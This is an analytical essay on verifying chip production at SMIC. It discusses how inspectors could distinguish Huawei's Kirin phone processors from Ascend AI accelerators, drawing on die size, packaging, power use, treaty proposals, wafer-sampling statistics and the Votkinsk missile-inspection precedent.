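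Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, questions how much logic the chip stacks, because most of the lower die is cache and input-output circuitry. Geekerwan's analysis suggests that Huawei did more than put a separate cache chip under a processor. The main blocks extend across both dies. In the fastest processor core, for example, most of the execution units are on the upper die and their caches are directly below. For a monitor, how much logic is stacked matters less than the manufacturing method, which is the same either way.

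The chip also has about 80,000 copper-filled holes through its lower die, which carry power and signals up from the substrate. These holes and the empty space around them take up about 8 per cent of the die's usable area. Silicon interposers have the same kind of holes, so an X-ray test based only on the presence of such holes would now classify this phone chip as an accelerator. But the phone chip's lower die measures only 121 mm², compared with at least 2,200 mm² for the 910C's interposer.

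In Huawei's chips, copper bonding between logic dies will be better evidence of a phone processor than of an accelerator for the next few years. TrendForce expects the first Ascend with LogicFolding to be the 990, around 2030. Huawei is developing more phone chips in the meantime, and tests of the 2027 Kirin had gone as expected by mid-October, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. But other companies could use copper bonding in accelerators sooner. SJ Semiconductor lists high-performance computing as a main use for its version of the process.

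It is unclear who bonds the Kirin's dies. At the end of June, SJ Semiconductor had tested its copper-bonding process from start to finish but had not begun mass production. Huawei unveiled a mass-produced chip only ten weeks later, so another company probably did the bonding. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, already uses a similar process for flash memory, and SMIC or one of Huawei's own plants could also have done it. A monitor watching only the well-known packaging firms might therefore miss this step for phones now and for Ascends later.

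Sales of bonding machines are also poor evidence of AI production. The Dutch company Besi, which makes machines that bond individual dies to a wafer, earned 27 per cent of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter, Epoch AI reports. This rise doesn't show that China was preparing to make more accelerators, because the figures don't show what Besi's Chinese customers are making. They are also a poor guide to phone production. Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers, and the leading supplier of those, EV Group, doesn't publish its sales.

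### Which differences are likely to last?

The total area of the logic dies still separates phone chips from accelerators, but the number of dies no longer does, because the Kirin 9050 Pro and the Ascend 950 both have two main dies. The Kirin's two dies total 241 mm², while the Ascend's compute dies alone total about 800 mm². If Huawei stacked a third layer in a phone chip, the total would be about 360 mm², still less than half the Ascend's.

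Package size should be even harder to disguise. The Kirin 9030's die is about 12 mm across, so its package might be 15 mm across. SJ Semiconductor can make packages more than 75 mm across for large chips, and a 75 mm package has 25 times the area of a 15 mm one. That is too large for a phone, and an accelerator with several large dies and more than 100 GB of memory can't fit in a phone processor's package.

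Power is another lasting difference. At 0.8 volts, a 10 W phone chip draws 12.5 amperes, while a 500 W accelerator draws 625. The accelerator therefore needs many more power contacts, much thicker copper in its substrate and a large cooler. LogicFolding may widen the gap. IT之家 reports Huawei's claim that, at equal performance, the Kirin 9050 Pro's AI block uses 66 per cent less power than before and its graphics processor 58 per cent less. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives Huawei's figure of a 41 per cent improvement in power efficiency. These are Huawei's own measurements, but a phone's battery and thin case limit the chip's power whatever its design.

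Server processors and switch chips can be large and use hundreds of watts, as accelerators do, but memory helps tell them apart. Server processors and switch chips usually have no main memory in the package, while the 910C and both versions of the Ascend 950 appear to have about 100 GB or more. A monitor could look for packages that are more than about 40 mm across and contain at least 64 GB of memory. Every current Ascend accelerator discussed here would probably meet both conditions, and no Kirin phone chip would.

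Huawei could get around the memory condition by moving the memory from the package to the circuit board. Epoch AI compares the 950PR with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same memory bandwidth and similar computing performance. Nvidia puts that chip's memory on the board around the package. A 950PR built the same way would look much like a server processor from the outside, and a monitor would have to examine the dies or the finished card to identify it.

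Small inference chips are harder to identify by their packaging. A chip with one modest die and a few packages of phone-type memory might use no more power than a laptop processor. It would still count as an accelerator if Huawei sold it for servers, but its package might look like one for a PC or a car. The monitor would need to know where the chip was going, or return to the mask pattern to see how much of the die was matrix units.

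Packaging evidence also arrives late because of production delays and stored dies. A monitor who needs to know what SMIC is making now can use this evidence to check earlier wafer counts, but not to replace them.

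## What would inspectors inside the fab have to do?

A monitor needs people or instruments at the fab to learn what SMIC is making now. Researchers have proposed fab inspections as part of several kinds of AI agreement, mostly ones that would limit AI training or the supply of AI chips. They mainly considered Nvidia's chips and TSMC's fabs, and focused more on counting chips than on distinguishing two products made on the same line.

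### What the proposals ask for

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how a country could secretly obtain AI chips. A fab could understate the output of its declared machines or run undeclared ones, or the country could build a whole fab in secret. For catching understated output, Baker lists instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on purchases of materials, and portal monitoring, a permanent watch on a site's gates and fence. To find hidden machines, inspectors would search the fab and compare the building with its declared layout. Baker intends the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, and calls it "not a policy suggestion".

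Power readings and purchase records would help a monitor at SMIC estimate the total number of wafers, but not how many are for Kirin and how many for Ascend. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper limit on output, which wouldn't separate the two chips either. Suppose a lithography machine handles 200 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, and each 7nm-class wafer goes through a machine 80 times. One machine is then enough for 1,500 wafers a month, and 40 machines for 60,000. Estimating total output in these ways would narrow the largest uncertainty in the outside estimates.

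Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to check that they contain agreed control mechanisms. Inspectors could use the same access to check which product a wafer carries.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also proposes cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. It recommends that firms document every transfer of components along the supply chain. Interviews could be especially useful on a shared line, because an engineer who works on a product is likely to know if its label is false.

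*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes two rules that fab inspections could enforce: a limit on the number of chips and a requirement to make only authorised designs. The second suits SMIC better, since inspectors could compare each wafer with a list of known designs and would not have to judge an unfamiliar chip on the spot. To classify a design in the first place, they could use its layout or a teardown, the two sources of evidence that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends for estimating a chip's performance.

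The most detailed legal text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chips from fabrication until they are installed in a declared data centre. Production of AI chips would stop wherever tracking is not feasible. The article leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to annexes that nobody has written yet.

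If SMIC had to stop making Ascends but could continue making Kirins, inspectors would still have to check that the wafers declared as Kirins were Kirins. Scher and colleagues accept that even a complete ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring of fabs that make other chips. Only closing the whole line would make these checks unnecessary, but that would also end production of Huawei's phone processors.

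*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which three include fab inspections and six include some form of production tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking technically feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, three companies make HBM and only ASML makes EUV machines. These bottlenecks help little at SMIC, which makes its 7nm-class chips without EUV and produces the compute dies for an accelerator that probably has no HBM. The paper also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be the hardest ones at SMIC.

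### Are phone and AI chips "easily differentiated"?

According to the notes to the draft treaty, AI chips and smartphone chips can share a manufacturing process, but the chips themselves are "easily differentiated". Scher and colleagues would recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication components, "among other factors".

Inspectors could usually tell finished AI accelerators from smartphone chips by checking for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and matrix units, but neither criterion is reliable for Huawei's current products. The Ascend 950PR probably has no HBM, and Kirin smartphone chips also contain small matrix units, so inspectors would have to measure how much of the die those units occupy.

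The HBM criterion can't be used on wafers, because even a 910C gets its memory only at the packaging plant. Inspectors would have to rely on the pattern of the logic dies. A Kirin and an Ascend could still look nearly alike after the first fin layers, but the difference in die size is obvious on a finished wafer.

"Easily differentiated" is therefore a fair description of Huawei's current finished wafers, though because of their die size, not HBM. It is wrong for wafers early in production. Elsewhere in the same document, Scher and colleagues write more cautiously that a chip's function is difficult to discern from its outward characteristics. They also say that new designs could make their criteria obsolete.

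### From the declaration to the packaging plant

Inspectors could do most of their work at the end of the line, because finished wafers are the easiest to identify and reveal the least about how SMIC made them. One workable arrangement starts with an agreed list of products. For each product, SMIC would declare the die dimensions and whether the chip is an accelerator or other logic. Inspectors could check these declarations against purchased samples, right away for products already on sale and after release for new ones.

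When a box of up to 25 wafers completes its last step in the fab, SMIC records the serial number and product of every wafer in it. SMIC must not be able to change this record afterwards, or it could correct a false entry once the inspectors picked that wafer.

The box then waits in a holding room, perhaps for a day. At 60,000 wafers a month, the room would contain about 2,000 wafers in 80 boxes. Baker suggests a similar minimum stay for AI chips in data centres, so that an operator can't always claim that the chips inspectors want to see have just left. The inspectors choose wafers at random from the boxes in the room and measure the spacing of the dies with a camera. If the spacing fits the declared product, the wafer goes back in its box. If it doesn't, the inspectors can check the mask records or compare a die with its layout. They should also do these further checks on a few wafers that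 pass, because an accelerator die could be the same size as a phone die.

Finally, the inspectors seal the box, and the packaging plant reports the seal and serial numbers when the box arrives. Suppose SMIC declares 3,500 Ascend 950 wafers in a month and the packaging plants receive 3,300. The other 200 should be in storage or in transit, where inspectors can count them. This comparison doesn't depend on yield because both figures count wafers. If a plant received SMIC wafers without a seal, that would be evidence of an unmonitored exit from the fab.

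The declarations give the AI share, and the random checks limit how far off that figure can be. If SMIC declares 7,000 accelerator wafers out of 20,000, the share is 35 per cent. If the checks show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of all wafers are misdeclared, the true share is at most 36 per cent. The outside estimate based on known products ranged from 25 to 56 per cent.

### How many wafers to check

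If a fraction f of the wafers is misdeclared, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, so:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

At f = 0.01 the answer is 299 checks. Baker gives a more general version of the formula for inspecting chips in data centres.

| Share misdeclared | Wafers a month, out of 20,000 | Wafers a month, out of 60,000 | Checks needed |
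|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 6,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 200 | 600 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 60 | 2,995 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of wafers that are misdeclared and hardly at all on the size of the fab. But 1 per cent of a larger fab's output is more hardware. At 0.2 defects per cm², with 80 per cent of packages surviving assembly, 200 hidden wafers a month would supply about 61,000 Ascend 950s a year, or 4 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output. Hiding 600 wafers a month would supply about 184,000, or 12 per cent. Inspectors would need about 900 checks to detect 200 misdeclared wafers among 60,000.

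Inspectors could also do fewer checks and accept slower detection. With 100 checks a month, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent violation in the first month and a 95 per cent chance within three months.

Inspectors should check one wafer from each of 300 boxes rather than all 300 wafers in 12 boxes. The wafers in a box usually all carry the same product, so checking every one gives little more information than checking one. If 1 per cent of boxes were misdeclared, checking 12 boxes would find a misdeclared one only 11 per cent of the time.

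Measurement errors have a smaller effect. If the camera recognised only 90 per cent of misdeclared wafers, the inspectors would need 332 checks instead of 299. False alarms could cause more political trouble. If the camera wrongly flagged one honest wafer in 1,000, there would be a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. The inspectors would therefore need a second test before accusing anyone.

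All these figures assume that SMIC can neither predict which wafers inspectors will choose nor refuse to hand them over. If a fab misdeclares 1 per cent of its wafers, inspectors should find three of them on average in 300 checks. If SMIC could say that those three had been dropped or were urgently needed elsewhere, the remaining checks would find nothing wrong. The agreement would have to treat a missing wafer as a failed check until SMIC produced it.

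The figures also hold only if every wafer passes through the holding room. Inspectors can't select a wafer that leaves by another route, however many checks they do. Two hundred wafers fill only eight boxes, which would fit in a van. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the track between SMIC's two linked buildings, as well as scrap, test wafers and any unfinished wafers sent to another fab.

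Bookkeeping can help a little, but watching the exits is more reliable. The number of blank wafers entering the fab should equal the number that leave, plus the number SMIC scraps and any increase in the number still in production. But if production takes three months, a line that starts 20,000 wafers a month has about 60,000 in progress. A counting error of 1 per cent would amount to 600 wafers, three times the number that the 300 checks are meant to find.

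### The missile factory at Votkinsk

American inspectors faced a similar problem in 1988 at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. The factory had assembled the SS-20, a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the treaty's inspections, the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar first stages, travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister in a railcar.

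The treaty allowed up to 30 Americans to watch the gate and patrol the fence day and night for up to 13 years, but not to enter the plant. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile at random and look inside its open canister. If one canister in ten had held an SS-20, eight openings would have had a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one. That chance is a reasonable deterrent, but too low to rely on alone. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

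The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans used 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that measured the outside of each vehicle. A computer then calculated whether the vehicle was large enough to contain a banned item. At Magna, the Soviet inspectors made the same check with a striped pole.

The main check at Votkinsk was to be CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the second stage, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It took much longer to introduce than the rest of the equipment. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures, and Soviet engineers had to finish the building for it. It was still not working at the end of the first year, and the US government did not consider the monitoring fully operational without it. The two governments agreed on detailed procedures in December 1989,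 and the last of the equipment was installed in January 1990.

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but the Soviet side disagreed, raising questions about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that Soviet officials also worried that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel or reveal details of its design.

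On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but Soviet officials refused. Both sides kept watch over the railcar in a nearby building for more than a week, while the factory's fines for late delivery reached $27,000. On 9 March the Soviet staff opened the canister. The inspectors shone flashlights inside and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25. The railcar then left without a scan, and two more followed that day after only a manual inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history.

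The US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out a solution. They changed the procedures to address the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the agreement. By the end of March it was scanning railcars. The Moscow Times reported that the Americans classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. The monitoring continued until 31 May 2001, according to *Making the World Safer*, a publication of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

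Inspectors at SMIC would find it easier to tell the products apart by size. An Ascend 950 compute die has almost three times the area of a Kirin 9030, while the missiles' second stages differed in length by only 7 per cent. The traffic would also be manageable. If the fab made 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, about 185 to 550 full boxes would leave each week. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and the Soviet inspectors monitored every one that left.

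Controlling the exits would be harder, however. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but someone could carry a box of wafers out of a fab by hand. The INF Treaty also allowed no SS-20s, so finding one would have proved a violation. If an agreement let SMIC make some accelerators, inspectors would have to keep an accurate count of them all, because finding one would not prove a violation.

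Monitoring at Votkinsk ran for almost two years without CargoScan, its most important instrument. To avoid a similar dispute at SMIC, it would be better to settle before inspections begin what a camera may record, where it stores the data and what happens if it breaks down.

### Secrets, disruption and consent

SMIC's most obvious objection would be that inspectors might steal its recipes or its customers' designs. The arrangement described above limits that risk by keeping inspectors at the end of the line, just as the treaty kept the Americans outside the plant at Votkinsk. For the same reason, Wasil and colleagues recommend giving inspectors enough access to detect a violation but not enough to learn the details of the work.

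The camera could also keep its pictures hidden and report only whether a wafer matches its declared class. The infrared scanner at Votkinsk worked a little like this, since its computer turned measurements into a decision about size. But SMIC would worry that the camera secretly stored images, and the inspectors would worry that SMIC had programmed it to approve everything. One solution is for the two sides to build several identical cameras together. Each side could pick one to take apart, and a third could go into service. The inspectors could then regularly test the camera in service with wafers whose contents both sides knew.

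Military chips would be a harder problem if SMIC made them on the same lines. China might refuse to let foreigners examine them even with such a camera. An agreement could exempt a fixed number of wafers, but SMIC could use the exemption to hide accelerators. Exempting 200 wafers a month would leave room for 61,000 Ascend 950s a year, the same number as a 1 per cent violation in a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month. Negotiators would have to decide whether to accept that risk. Alternatively, SMIC could let the camera measure the die spacing of military wafers but allow no closer examination.

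Disruption should be easier to limit. The inspectors would not need to enter the cleanroom or stop a machine, and a day in the holding room adds little to a process that takes months. Photographing a wafer does not damage it, although SMIC would want to handle the wafers itself to avoid contamination. Because taking a die apart destroys it, inspectors should do that rarely, and preferably after the packaging plant has cut up the wafer. Even short delays can cause friction, as the fines at Votkinsk showed, so the agreement should specify who pays for them.

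China would have strong reasons to refuse even if all these problems were solved. The United States could use accurate wafer counts to judge how well its export controls were working. Monitoring the track between SMIC's two buildings could be particularly damaging for China. If inspectors proved that advanced wafers passed through the building that was still off the US Entity List in October 2024, Washington would have a reason to stop that building's imports of foreign tools. China would probably want a guarantee that nobody could use the inspectors' findings to impose new controls, and a US government might find that hard to give.

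Reciprocity could make inspections more acceptable. The Soviet Union opened Votkinsk to inspectors in exchange for access to Magna, and China could ask for the same checks at American fabs. An international body might also be more welcome than American inspectors. In a study of past treaties, Uppsala University (2026) found that inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the other party. Remote monitoring would suit a fab because permanent cameras would cause less disturbance than visitors.

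The draft treaty offers China less than it may seem to. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, a major change from current US policy. But SMIC also wants chipmaking equipment, and Scher and colleagues would allow transfers of it only with the unanimous consent of the treaty's executive council. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

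### What has been tried

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections, including those of fabs, as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Much of the evidence for that rating concerns data centres, where inspectors would count finished chips. The review also notes that the most demanding kind of AI audit, which includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests and continuous monitoring for deception, is considered not yet feasible by its own proponents. The arrangement for SMIC falls somewhere between these two cases.

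Most of its parts exist separately, either in fabs or in arms control.

| Part | In working fabs | In arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Records by product | Routine for the fab's own use; US rules require quarterly reports on some customers' chips | States declare nuclear material and missiles |
| Optical measurement of dies | Routine, to find defects | No known use |
| Random checks | Routine, for quality control | Eight canister openings a year at Votkinsk |
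| Seals and cameras | Cameras for the fab's own security | More than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites |
| Watching the exits | The fab's own security | Votkinsk and Magna |
| Camera that reports only a class | No known use | Votkinsk's infrared scanner came closest |

Scher and colleagues quote the figures for seals and cameras from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors work at nuclear sites whose operators have had decades to get used to them. There appears to be no public record of foreign inspectors drawing wafers at random in a chip fab, or of anyone testing a camera that reports only a wafer's class. Researchers have compared dies with their layouts, but only in a laboratory and on chips no more advanced than 28nm.

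TSMC could run a first test without SMIC's consent or a treaty. It also makes both phone processors and accelerators, and it knows which wafers are which. It could put such a camera at the end of one line for a month and compare the results with its own records. That would show how often the camera makes mistakes, but not how well it works when a fab is trying to deceive it.
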